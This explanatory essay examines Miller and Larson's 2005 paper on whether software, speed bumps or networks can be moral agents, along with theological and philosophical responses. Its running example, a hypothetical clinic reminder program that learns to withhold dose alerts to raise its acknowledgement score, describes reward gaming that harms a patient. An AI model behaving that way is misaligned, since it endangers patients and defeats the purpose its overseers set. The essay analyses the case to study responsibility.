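# "Angels and Artifacts": Keith W. Miller and David K. Larson on moral agents in computing networks

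## The 2005 paper and the question it asks

*Angels and artifacts: Moral agents in the age of computers and networks*, by Miller and Larson, is a paper in computer ethics, the field that studies what people who build and use computers owe to others. It is about moral agency, or whether anything other than a human being can do right or wrong, and what follows for people who write software if something can. The *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* published it on 31 August 2005 (volume 3, number 3, pages 151 to 157). A version had appeared that June in the proceedings of the Eighth Annual Ethics & Technology Conference in St. Louis, where, according to Larson, it ranked among the five best papers.

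The computer science bibliography dblp lists four other articles in the same issue. They concern misinformation, trust in online commerce, ways of judging future technologies, and the Grokster case, a lawsuit over whether companies that distribute file-sharing software are liable when users copy music illegally. The Grokster article is the closest in subject to Miller and Larson's, because both deal with how far a program's maker is responsible for what happens after its release.

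Keith W. Miller and David K. Larson both worked at the University of Illinois at Springfield and came to the subject from software. Miller was a computer scientist who had long worked on program testing. His publication list, *Keith Miller Peer-Reviewed Publications*, includes a 1992 article on estimating the probability of failure when tests have found no errors, and a 1997 article on predicting how badly "good" software can behave. He also wrote the published accounts of the software engineering code of ethics with Donald Gotterbarn and Simon Rogerson. The two main professional bodies in computing, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, had approved the code by 1999.

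Larson had worked in state government for more than thirty years. His career record, *Experience*, lists jobs from computer operator at the Illinois Department of Transportation in 1968 to manager of interactive systems at the Illinois State Police, a post he left in July 2001. He had taught computing part-time since 1982, and at Springfield he became a professor of management information systems, the study of how organisations use computers.

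Miller and Larson published three papers together in 2005, and the two besides "Angels and Artifacts" give a fair idea of how they work. One is about bugs. The other, *Agile software development*, applies two classic tools of moral philosophy, utilitarian analysis (which weighs outcomes) and deontological analysis (which considers duties), to a choice between programming methods.

### Moral agents and the people behind them

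A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong. On the traditional view, others can also hold a moral agent morally responsible, which means the agent is answerable for an action or its effects and can be praised or blamed for them. Nobody thinks a storm acts wrongly when it sinks a ship, but a captain who ignored the forecast may well have acted wrongly.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical reasoning into machines, quotes the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition of a moral agent. Himma defines it as an agent that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the standard cases. He adds that it must be conscious and have intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. The survey reports his view that the machines of the day did not seem to have either.

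An artifact is a thing people make for a purpose, such as a hammer or a speed bump. A computing artifact is one that includes a running program. An artificial agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step human direction. A program that monitors a mailbox and deletes junk is an agent in this sense, but it would take much more to show that it could deserve blame for deleting the wrong message.

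The philosopher James Moor proposed a scale that helps keep the two senses apart. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes the lowest level as ethical-impact agents, whose operation merely has moral effects. Implicit ethical agents have no ethics explicitly added to their software. Explicit ethical agents draw on ethical knowledge or reasoning when they decide. Full ethical agents make moral judgments and can justify them, and the survey puts only humans in this class. Nearly any machine that affects people has a place on the scale, and the dispute is over which machines, if any, belong at the top.

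An ordinary bug shows why the question matters to programmers. In *Silver bullets for little monsters*, Larson and Miller (2005) discuss three common bugs, including the memory leak, in which a program keeps requesting working memory and fails to release it. The program appears to work normally for hours or days, until the memory runs out and it slows down or stops.

Suppose that a program of this kind reminds the nurses in a clinic when each patient's next dose is due. One night it runs out of memory and halts, and a patient misses a dose and is harmed. The program caused the harm in the way a snapped cable does, so investigators look for the people responsible: the developer who forgot to release the memory, the tester who never ran the program for longer than an hour, the manager who cut the testing short, and the clinic that had no backup. Any of them can explain what they did, admit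 fault and do better. The chain of responsibility ends in people, but it is already longer than traditional theories of responsibility assume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), those theories usually describe human agents whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences, and technology complicates the picture.

If the program counts as a moral agent, part of the blame could belong to it, and a developer might hope to carry less. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how blame divides. If the total is fixed, any blame assigned to the program reduces the humans' share. If several parties can each be fully to blame, as when a supervisor knowingly lets an employee cheat a customer, the program's guilt does not excuse anyone else. Calling a program a moral agent therefore does not by itself excuse its developer, but it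 raises a question about sharing blame that would not arise with a snapped cable.

The leak is an easy case because someone left out an instruction. The case is harder if the reminder program learns from the nurses' behaviour that they dismiss its alerts during the change of shift, and it stops sending alerts at that hour. A patient then misses a dose. No line of the code is faulty, and no person wrote the rule that caused the harm. The developer wrote a procedure for forming rules, and the program used it to form this one from data collected at the clinic.

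### From the gods to the network

Miller and Larson begin their abstract by saying that philosophers have traditionally ascribed moral agency "almost exclusively to humans". They then give two exceptions. Aristotle discussed the possibility that the Greek gods were moral agents, and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas discussed the same possibility for angels. Philosophers had therefore at least considered the question for beings other than humans, so asking it about machines is less of a break with the past than it looks.

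Miller and Larson report that angels were suspected of lacking enough independence from God to make genuine moral choices. This doubt concerns where an angel's choices come from, so it would remain however intelligent the angel was. A program also has a maker, and greater intelligence alone would not remove the same doubt about it.

Miller and Larson then list three newer candidates in the abstract. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had suggested in 2004 that AI programs meeting certain criteria may become moral agents, and had proposed a new definition of moral agency to clarify the relation between humans and programs. Other philosophers, along with scholars in science and technology studies (the study of how science, technology and society shape one another), were asking whether artifacts not designed to imitate human intelligence might still embody a kind of moral agency. Miller and Larson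 cite Bruno Latour for the stock example, the speed bump. The last candidate is a computer network, with its connections and distributed intelligence, for which they cite Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser.

These candidates challenge different parts of the ordinary idea of an agent. An AI program at least resembles a human agent, because it takes in information and selects among actions. A speed bump does neither, so anyone who grants it moral agency has either dropped the requirement that an agent have a mind or begun to use the words in a new sense. With a network, it may be unclear where one agent stops and another begins, or which of them acted. A definition broad enough to include all of these candidates might not distinguish the captain from the storm.

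Miller and Larson then write that the philosophical arguments may have consequences for software developers and for the people whom computing affects. They set out to examine ideas about artificial moral agency "from the perspective of a software developer", which is a narrower task than settling what moral agency is. Even if philosophers leave that question open, a developer has to decide before the delivery date how much testing is enough and what the program may do unsupervised.

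### Software that changes after delivery

Larson has summarised the argument on his website. It starts from software that learns as it operates and encounters new situations, because such learning "may indicate some form of moral agency". He and Miller conclude that software engineers must ensure, as far as possible, that the software behaves in keeping with a computing professional's ethical responsibilities to the public interest. They argue that engineers take on a growing burden of trying to predict and control the effects as learning software spreads and acts more independently on what it has learned.

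In the central step of their argument, Miller and Larson hold that an engineer must consider what a program will become once it starts to interact, adapt and behave autonomously. They think the older approach of predicting the intended and unintended consequences of the program as delivered is no longer enough. In the clinic, the developer should have checked that the reminder program worked on the day of installation and also asked what it might learn from a ward full of tired people who dismiss alerts.

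As Larson states it, the conclusion depends on the engineer's existing duty to the public and on the fact that the program learns and acts with some independence. Because the program's moral agency is not a premise, people who find the idea of a guilty program absurd can accept the conclusion. So can people who think a learning program might be a moral agent, provided they also think more than one party can be fully to blame. This makes the position harder to reject, but it also leaves unclear how much the comparison with angels and speed bumps contributes, since a speed bump does not learn and the duty appears to follow without any theory of agency.

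An obvious objection is that it seems unfair to give designers a duty to predict what a learning program will do. Learning is useful precisely where the designer cannot write down the right behaviour in advance, and what the program learns will depend on data the designer has never seen. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed.

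The words "as far as possible" weaken this objection somewhat, but they also leave the size of the burden vague. A better reply draws on the pairing of prediction with control. A developer who cannot foresee what a program will learn can still limit what it may change, keep a record of the changes, continue testing after delivery and give the clinic a way to restore an earlier version. The developer also knew at the time of release that the program would change. Choosing to release it anyway, into a place where a missed alert can hurt someone, is an ordinary human act for which people are held responsible. It is harder to say how widely this reply applies, since it works well for a developer who took no precautions but less well for one who took all the reasonable ones and was unlucky.

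### The paper's sources and what came after

The seven works Miller and Larson cite in the abstract come from philosophy, theology, and science and technology studies. They could draw on their own work for the developer's side. Besides the articles on the code of ethics, Miller lists a 1994 ethical analysis of how people build and use software, titled "How good is good enough?", and a 1999 article on the ethical problems facing people who certify software.

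Miller kept the paper's approach in later work, including a 2011 paper on trusting artificial agents and a 2015 paper on when a developer may build deception into a program, both written with Frances Grodzinsky and Marty Wolf. The abstracts of both papers on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, repeat the phrase "from the perspective of a software developer." The statement of principles known as The Rules is also concerned with who is responsible for a program. Miller (2011) recounts in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* that it grew out of a workshop in March 2010.

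*The Hermon Moment* (2026) also uses a comparison with angels, to examine how people tell stories about groups of AI agents, including those involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its angels are the Watchers of the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text, who swear an oath together and descend to Earth to take human wives. The later judgment punishes those who swore, but the text still attributes particular deeds to particular angels. *The Hermon Moment* argues that people who narrate the Hugging Face incident tend to project responsibility onto the agents as a collective. It states that AI agents are not angels, but resemble them in function and relationship. Its comparison also differs from the one in Miller and Larson's abstract. The Watchers raise the problem of dividing blame among many agents who acted together, whereas the difficulty Miller and Larson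 took from the older debate concerns a single angel and the God who made it.

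## Angels: whether a made being can make its own moral choices

One way to spell out the old doubt about angels, that they depended too heavily on God to choose for themselves, is this:

1. A being makes a genuine moral choice only if the choice originates in that being and not in someone else.
2. God gave each angel its whole nature, including the intellect and will with which it chooses.
3. If one being gives another the whole nature with which it chooses, the choices originate in the giver.
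4. So an angel's choices originate in God, and the angel makes no genuine moral choices.

The argument works just as well if we replace the angel with a program and God with a programmer. The programmer supplies the code that the program uses to select its actions, so the selections originate in the programmer. Most people readily accept that conclusion about programs. But anyone who believes that God made human beings can also replace the angel with a human, and the argument then excuses every human wrongdoer. A Christian theologian therefore had a strong reason to find a fault in it.

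### Aquinas on the angels' free choice

Aquinas discusses angels at length in the *Summa Theologiae*, his thirteenth-century textbook of theology. In *Question 59. The will of the angels*, which New Advent publishes online in the 1920 English translation, he says that angels have free will, and in a higher degree than humans.

Aquinas compares an arrow, a sheep and a being with an intellect. The arrow flies at the target because an archer sends it there, and it makes no judgment. The sheep runs from the wolf because it judges the wolf harmful, but nature implanted that judgment. A being with an intellect understands goodness in general and can therefore judge whether a particular thing is good. Aquinas calls such a judgment free and concludes that "wherever there is intellect, there is free-will". One objection is that choosing requires deliberation, which angels do not need because they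 see the truth at once. Aquinas replies that deliberation is only the human way of choosing.

Aquinas accepts that God made the angels but denies that their God-given nature determines their choices. In New Advent's *Question 62. The perfection of the angels in the order of grace*, he holds that a rational creature's nature comes directly from God, while its acts come from the creature itself. He takes the same view of grace, the special help he thinks God gave the angels at their creation. Grace inclines an angel towards God without forcing it, so an angel that has grace can fail to use it and sin.

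Aquinas thinks angels can do wrong because they are created beings, even though their dependence on a creator was supposed to disqualify them as moral agents. He argues in New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin* that to sin is to depart from a rule that an act ought to follow. A craftsman could never engrave badly if his hand were itself the rule for engraving. In the same way, God's will cannot go wrong because it is its own rule, but every created will is subject to a rule outside itself and can depart from it.

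Aquinas thinks a being can be free without being able to do wrong. The angels who chose well now see God directly and can no longer sin, yet he considers them freer than humans. He compares this to reasoning, where a good reasoner can draw many conclusions from the same principles, and a tendency to draw invalid ones is a defect. It follows that a program that never did anything forbidden could still be free, but the reason for its good behaviour would matter. The blessed angel avoids sin because it understands what is good, while a program whose developer has disabled a command cannot use it, whatever the program understands.

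### The first act and the first release

In article 5 of question 63, the passage closest to software, Aquinas asks whether the devil could have sinned in the first instant of his existence. Some theologians had said no, arguing that creation and sin are two events and cannot both be complete in one instant. Aquinas finds this unconvincing because instantaneous changes can coincide. He gives the example of the moon lighting the air in the same instant that the sun lights the moon.

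Aquinas's own reason is that a thing can act as soon as it exists, but an operation that begins with its existence comes from whatever gave it its nature. Fire rises at once because of what produced it, and a leg that is defective from birth limps from the start because something went wrong in its generation. God made the angels and cannot be the cause of sin, so no angel's first act could have been sinful. In the next article, Aquinas adds that the devil probably fell immediately after that first act. He treats time for angels as the succession of their mental acts. The first act was good in all of them, and the good and bad angels separated at the second.

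Aquinas also holds that the angels could earn merit in that first instant, even though they could not sin in it. He explains that everything in merit comes from God, but not everything in sin does. But if the first act belongs to God so fully that any fault in it would be his, it is hard to see why the angel should get the credit.

The reminder program in the clinic fits the first half of the story well. If it leaks memory and halts on its first night, the defect is like the leg's limp, and we can trace it straight to the developer. If the program has learned months later to withhold alerts during the change of shift, we can trace that fault to the developer less directly. This gives some support to Miller and Larson's decision to focus on how software changes after delivery.

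It does much less to show that the program has become a moral agent. On Aquinas's view, the angel's second act is its own because the angel has an intellect and a will, not merely because the act comes second. A sheep can learn to fear a particular dog and still have no free judgment. A reminder program that sounds a bell at eight o'clock is like the arrow, and one that learns from the nurses' behaviour is at most like the sheep. It has found a pattern in the dismissed alerts, but it cannot judge whether withholding them is good, and learning alone would not give it that ability.

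The program also depends on other people in a way that the highest of the fallen angels did not. Aquinas thinks that this angel fell by free choice alone, and that he led the others to sin by urging them, without compelling them. Two copies of the reminder program will behave differently because the nurses in two clinics behave differently. Given the same data and random numbers, the copies would stay identical, so any difference between them comes from outside. This does not prove that the program makes no choices, since many modern philosophers think a rational agent can be responsible even for an act that was fully predetermined.

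### Makers who are not God

Aquinas's argument about the first instant depends on a maker who cannot be at fault. Programmers make mistakes, so a program can go wrong the first time it runs. Programmers also answer to outside rules, such as professional codes and the law, so by Aquinas's account of sin they are capable of wrongdoing. Whether the maker tested the work properly is often the first question to ask about a program, but Aquinas never has to ask it about the angels.

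Foresight also affects how much blame a developer deserves. Aquinas thinks God knew in advance which angels would fall and was not to blame, but a developer who knew the program would stop sending alerts at the change of shift and installed it anyway would certainly be to blame. A developer who did not know has some excuse, though a poor one if a week's trial on the ward would have revealed the problem.

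The developer also did not create the program's whole world. Someone else drew up the staff rota, and the nurses were dismissing alerts for reasons of their own. In one respect a program is more independent of its maker than an angel is, because software can keep running for years after its author has changed jobs, while Aquinas holds that no creature can exist except under God.

In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, a 2024 essay in The Conversation, David Danks and Mike Kirby try to use the comparison despite these differences. In the medieval view they describe, the intellect presents possible actions and the will chooses among them. For example, on a rainy day the intellect recommends an umbrella, and the will picks the red one. Danks and Kirby suggest that developers supply an AI system's "intellect" when they choose its learning methods and the responses open to it.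 The system then seems to have a "will" that selects within those limits.

They apply this to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The developer is responsible if they specified exactly how the taxi should behave at crosswalks. The taxi is responsible if it met an oddly painted crosswalk or had learned something the developer did not intend. Danks and Kirby admit that they disagree with each other about what should follow, such as whether the company is liable.

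The proposal usefully lets responsibility vary with the details, but it treats an unexpected selection as an act of will. The sheep's flight might surprise a shepherd, but Aquinas would still deny that the sheep acted freely. Danks and Kirby themselves say that self-driving taxis almost certainly lack abilities that most philosophers require of a moral agent, such as shaping their own values. Another problem, a practical one, is that a developer who tests less will be surprised more often, and each surprise would shift responsibility from the developer to the machine. Miller and Larson conclude nearly the opposite, because they think the engineer's burden grows as software learns.

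Xu (2023), in *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency*, keeps responsibility with humans. Xu, a theologian at Edinburgh, starts from a distinction in Protestant theology between an archetype (the original pattern) and an ectype (a copy). Human beings are copies of God and imitate God's creating, though only God creates out of nothing. A computing artifact is in turn a copy of humanity. Its makers pass on some of their moral values to it, and it has a partial moral agency that extends theirs. Xu's example is a machine that helps with pastoral care by sending Bible verses to people in trouble. It can take over some of a minister's routine work, but the minister remains responsible for the care.

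Xu concludes that the responsibility gap closes, because the responsible party is always a human moral agent. That follows if artifacts can never be more than partial agents, but the theological argument for this is weaker than it looks. Parents, like engineers, do not create out of nothing, yet their children grow up to be full moral agents. A believer can answer that God makes each child through its parents, but must then explain why God could not make a full moral agent through engineers. Xu is also inconsistent about the machine's own share of responsibility, and writes at one point that artificial moral agents can never escape moral responsibility.

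### Robots and manipulated people

Doubts about whether a made being can make its own moral choices do not depend on theology. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) begin with a weakness in the usual argument that robots cannot be responsible. Critics name a capacity that responsibility requires, such as emotion, and point out that robots lack it. Roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a conscious robot that has emotions, can reflect on its values and is aware of the consequences of its actions. They argue that even this robot might not be responsible, because it matters how the robot acquired these capacities.

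Hakli and Mäkelä take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two now have the same relevant psychology, but Mele counts only Ann as autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's character is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth than to the way Ann acquired hers.

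Unlike Beth, a new robot has no values of its own to lose. Mele addresses this situation with a second case, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values already in place, so there are no earlier values to override. Mele still regards the values as compelled if the agent did not arrange to have them and its psychology leaves it no way to get rid of them or seriously weaken them.

This also gives Hakli and Mäkelä an answer about robots that learn. A robot may learn to behave in ways its designers never predicted, but it needs an objective before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score, and the designers choose what earns the score. If the clinic's program learns this way and its score rises with the share of alerts that nurses acknowledge, it can raise the score by withholding the alerts they usually dismiss. The program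 finds this method itself, but it did not choose the objective and cannot give it up.

A familiar objection is that genes and upbringing shape people just as thoroughly. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of shaping matters, citing a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows sick of killing and ends as a peace activist. He could shed what his father had instilled in him. The reply has some force, but people also have some motives they cannot simply discard, and Hakli and Mäkelä accept that compulsion need not come from another agent. If starting with anything one cannot shed destroys responsibility, the argument may also rule out human responsibility.

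Aquinas suggests a solution. His angels cannot lose their inclination towards the good in general, and he treats that inclination as the basis of their freedom. An aim that broad leaves almost every particular choice open, while the clinic program's aim, "Get alerts acknowledged", leaves open only the means. If this is right, the narrowness of the program's aim is a bigger problem than the fact that someone gave it one, because the program cannot use so narrow an aim to judge anything else.

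Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, extend their conclusion to teams of people and machines, arguing that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible for what such a team does. On that view, Xu's partial moral agency could not justify partial blame.

### A design case and two replies

Philosophers use the term "design cases" for thought experiments, like the one about Mele's devil, in which someone designs an agent to act in a certain way. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) agreed that designed systems generally cannot be responsible, because they are not autonomous, but allowed that some special kinds of design might be exceptions. Gudmunsen has since argued that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although such agents are much harder to design under some theories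 than others.

Suppose the devil makes a grown man who values money above everything and already has reasons for thinking this is right. The man takes a job in a shop and empties the till. He understands that this is theft, nobody has threatened him, and he would have waited if the owner had been watching.

One reply is that his origin is irrelevant. On nonhistorical theories, responsibility depends only on what an agent is like when it acts. This man understands what he is doing and can adjust his conduct to reasons, so he is to blame for the theft. The devil can be fully to blame as well, like the supervisor of a cheating employee. This reply implies that Beth, the morning after the brainwashing, is as responsible for her conduct as Ann is for hers, which many people find hard to believe. It is the more permissive reply for an engineer, because how an agent got the right capacities does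 not matter, though building them may be extremely difficult.

It also implies that the man could be guilty of something he did in the first second of his life, which Aquinas thought impossible for an angel. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, returns to this problem and asks what people who think history matters to responsibility should say about a full-blown agent that has just come into existence and has never acted. They could require a responsible agent to have a certain kind of history, or they could settle for a weaker requirement.

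On historical theories, by contrast, the man's responsibility depends on more of his history. If the devil made his greed impossible to shed, he is not responsible for the theft. But suppose the devil left him able to change, and he spent ten years among honest people, listened to their objections, thought them over and kept his values. Then the theft is much more plausibly his own act, even though the devil made him and gave him his first values.

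An engineer who accepts the historical reply can build a responsible agent only if the agent can abandon the goals it was given. Gudmunsen's thesis proposes evolving artificial agents instead of designing them in the ordinary way, but this may not avoid the problem. If a drive can be compulsive without anyone having put it there, an evolved drive that the agent cannot give up undermines its responsibility as much as a programmed one.

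Few customers would also want an agent that could abandon its goals. A clinic, for example, would not want a reminder program that might decide reminders are unimportant. Miller and Larson hold that engineers must try to control what their software becomes, which would give engineers good reason not to build such an agent. On the historical view, engineers who are better at keeping a program to its purpose can shift less of the blame to it.

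## Programs, speed bumps and networks as moral agents

The debate about angels and designed agents is about whether a being assumed to have a mind makes its own choices. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue for a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. It only has to be an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil.

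Storms cause harm too, so it matters what Floridi and Sanders count as an agent. They define an agent relative to a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses when describing a system. A driver may describe a car by its speed and fuel, and a mechanic by the wear on its engine. Floridi and Sanders think we cannot sensibly ask whether something is an agent until we have said which features we are looking at.

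### Programs

At a given level of abstraction, an agent must meet three criteria. It must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It must be autonomous, in the limited sense that it can also change its state without a stimulus. And it must be adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. An ordinary thermostat is only interactive. A storm is presumably not adaptable, because it cannot change the physical laws by which it develops.

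Floridi and Sanders apply the criteria to Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Donald Michie built it from about 300 matchboxes, though today it would be a short program. Each box represents a position on the board and contains coloured beads, one colour for each legal move. To choose a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead of the colour picked from each box used in that game. If it draws or wins, the operator adds beads of those colours, with more for a win, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

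Suppose an observer sees only the moves and results of a long series of games. Menace responds to its opponent, and nothing the observer can see determines its next move. How it chooses moves also changes over the series. Menace meets all three criteria, so at this level it is an agent.

Another observer can also see inside the boxes. This observer sees that Menace always follows the same rule: find the right box, draw a bead, and adjust the beads after the game. The apparent changes in the rule were changes in the number of beads. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

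An obvious objection is that whether a program counts as an agent depends on the observer's level of abstraction. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues that no level is the natural one, and that the level Floridi and Sanders use for morality is too artificial and too simple to capture it. Floridi and Sanders hold that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, but this does not settle whether the clinic's reminder program is an agent, because two reasonable choices of level give opposite answers. The nurses cannot read its code and need to know how it behaves, so it is sensible for them to treat it as an agent. The developer has to look at the code and the stored data to correct it, and at that level it is not an agent.

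Miller and Larson write from the developer's point of view, from which the program no longer appears to be an agent. A developer who hoped to put some of the blame on the program would have to describe it as if its code were hidden. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply that Miller co-wrote, uses the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

The criterion of adaptability also has a problem. The developer of a large learning system may be able to read every number stored in it but not predict what it will do. By the reasoning applied to Menace, the system is not adaptable at the level of those numbers, because a fixed procedure updates them. Yet what the developer could have predicted matters far more for blame than whether the procedure is fixed.

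Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to decide whether an agent is good or evil. They express some feature of its behaviour as a number, and people set a limit on that number. The agent is good if all its actions respect the limit and evil if any action violates it. For the reminder program, the number might be the share of each week's dose alerts that it withholds, with a limit of 0.1 per cent. In a clinic with 2,000 alerts a week, the program could withhold two and remain good, but withholding a third would make it evil. People make the moral judgment when they choose what to count and where to set the limit.

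Floridi and Sanders hold that such a program can be accountable without being responsible. In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is the source of something good or evil, but responsible only if it also has the right mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare the program to a search-and-rescue dog, which can be the source of a good action even though nobody thinks it morally responsible. Similarly, people can modify or delete a harmful program without blaming it.

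The distinction is coherent, but "accountable" is an odd word for it. An accountable person can usually explain what happened and make amends, and the reminder program can do neither. Investigators could convey almost the same meaning by saying that the program caused the harm and needs repair.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson has a more practical objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that treating programs as independent moral agents disconnects them from the people who create, install and use them. Floridi and Sanders regard it as an advantage that investigators no longer have to find a responsible human in every case. But deleting the reminder program only protects future patients. Someone still has to answer to the patient who missed a dose and explain why the clinic let the program run unsupervised.

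### Speed bumps

A speed bump never changes its rules, so it would not qualify as an agent under these criteria. Bruno Latour, by contrast, sets out in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) to "give activity back to objects" and argues that techniques are a source of morality as well as of strength.

A town that wants drivers to slow down near a school can post a police officer, put up a sign or build a speed bump. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, explains that for Latour all of these enforce the same rule, and the speed bump takes over the officer's task. Latour calls anything that carries such a rule an agent or "actant", whether it is a person or an object.

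The speed bump also changes the driver's reason for slowing down. A driver who slows for the officer may be thinking of the children, or at least of the law, but one who cares about neither will still slow for the bump to protect the car. Latour likes the British name for the bump, and Berreby quotes him in a profile as saying, "The sleeping policeman will break your damn car."

In an essay from 1992, Latour makes a similar point about seat belts. He imagines a car that will not start until the driver has fastened the belt, and compares its driver with one who fastens the belt out of habit. A policeman watching from outside would see the same result in both cases, and Latour asks where the morality is. According to Brey, Latour answers that the driver, the car, its engineers and the police produce the moral action together. Latour thinks all human action depends on a network of people and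 things in this way.

Of the two drivers, the one with the habit will still fasten the belt in an old car that starts without it, while the other may not bother. Similarly, a driver who slows only to protect the suspension can speed up again after the bump. The town has made the street safer, which may be all it wanted, but it has not made the driver care about the children. These cases are a good reason to distinguish acting morally from being made to behave.

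Jozef Keulartz and colleagues, whose 2004 article Miller and Larson cite on speed bumps, defend a weaker claim. In the passage Brey quotes, they say it is useful to speak of artifacts as possible moral agents, "Not for ontological reasons, but for pragmatist ones." They recommend this way of speaking because it draws attention to what artifacts do, and do not claim to have discovered anything about what a speed bump is.

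Brey accepts that we should judge the label by its usefulness, but argues that it still fails. A good concept brings out something important without obscuring something else that matters. Calling a speed bump a moral agent brings out its influence on drivers but obscures the fact that moral agents, as people ordinarily understand them, can deliberate about right and wrong and answer for what they do. If a police officer waves traffic through too fast, a parent can complain and perhaps persuade the officer to stop, but the only way to change what a speed bump does is to rebuild it.

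Brey also considers a defence by Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, who distinguish a speed bump from a pothole. Both slow cars down, but only the bump was designed to do so. Powers and Johnson conclude that the bump has a kind of intention and is an agent. Brey replies that the intention belongs to the designers and traffic controllers. Their intentions are enough to explain why a car slows down, so we need not attribute any to the bump.

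Brey proposes the term "moral factor" instead of "moral agent" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A speed bump is an intentional moral factor and a pothole is an accidental one. People can be moral factors too, but only people bear responsibility. An engineer can therefore accept that artifacts are not morally neutral without assigning them any blame.

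These terms work well for speed bumps but less well for software that learns. Brey counts an artifact as an accidental moral factor if neither its designers nor its users intended its effect, so the reminder program that learned to withhold alerts belongs in the same category as the pothole. Unlike the pothole, however, the program developed this behavior by optimizing for an objective its developer had set. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for advanced systems that can reason about moral questions, but the reminder program cannot do that. It therefore falls between his categories, as most learning software probably does.

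### Networks

Miller and Larson cite a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser for the suggestion that a network might be a moral agent. That paper is mainly about how to build an artificial moral agent, including whether a computer could work out what ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* mentions that Allen, Varner and Zinser also discussed a Moral Turing Test for judging whether the builder had succeeded.

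In Alan Turing's original test, proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify it. One weakness is that the test covers only what a machine says about morality, and a machine that talks well about honesty might still deceive people.

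The test gives little support to the claim about networks. The judge sees only the answers and cannot tell whether one computer or a thousand produced them. A network might pass, but a single machine might too, so a pass would not show that the network's connections matter. Many networks, such as the equipment that carries messages around a clinic, could not take the test because they do not hold conversations.

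Floridi and Sanders offer better support. They say that an organisation can play the role of a moral agent, and their criteria apply to anything whose behaviour we can observe as a whole. Floridi (2013) later linked the renewed interest in the question to the spread of artificial agents and of systems that combine different kinds of agents.

A network can produce an outcome that none of its parts selected. Suppose three programs in the clinic send messages through the nurses' pagers. The reminder program sends one alert for each dose. The laboratory program repeats a test result every five minutes until someone acknowledges it. The paging program holds up to twenty messages and, when its queue is full, discards the oldest to make room for a new one. Each rule is reasonable, and each program passes its own tests. On a busy night, the laboratory's repeated messages fill the queue, the paging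 program discards a dose alert, and a patient misses the dose, although no programmer gave any of the programs a rule for skipping doses.

It does not follow that the network chose to skip the dose. Traffic jams also arise from the separate decisions of drivers who would all prefer to keep moving, but nobody thinks a jam makes decisions. Showing that a network is a moral agent would require evidence that it did something more like choosing, such as comparing possible outcomes and selecting one.

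Floridi's later work suggests how to respond to such cases without settling whether the network is an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that several morally neutral acts can combine to cause harm, and that the analysis should begin with the person harmed. Investigators then identify everything that causally contributed to the harm and adjust its behaviour. In the clinic, they might change all three programs, which is a sensible way to protect the next patient. Blaming all three programmers would be much less fair, particularly if none of them knew the other programs existed.

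Often, though, people in the network did have a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 passengers. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they did not dispute the Vincennes's identification because their captains believed that its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. It is hard to say how much blame each of these people deserves, but that is no reason to blame the network.

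### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, whom Miller and Larson also cite, argued in 2004 that learning machines create a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the less people can directly control a complex machine, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what it does. The reminder program's rule about the change of shift seems to be an example. The developer did not know the program had formed the rule, and the nurses who dismissed its alerts did not know they were training it.

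Some philosophers doubt that this is a new problem. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces to two older problems: the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for what, and the problem of whether a group can itself be an agent. *AI and Responsibility* goes further and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, since many agents are responsible when AI causes harm. On this view, the difficulty is the practical one of dealing with so many responsible agents.

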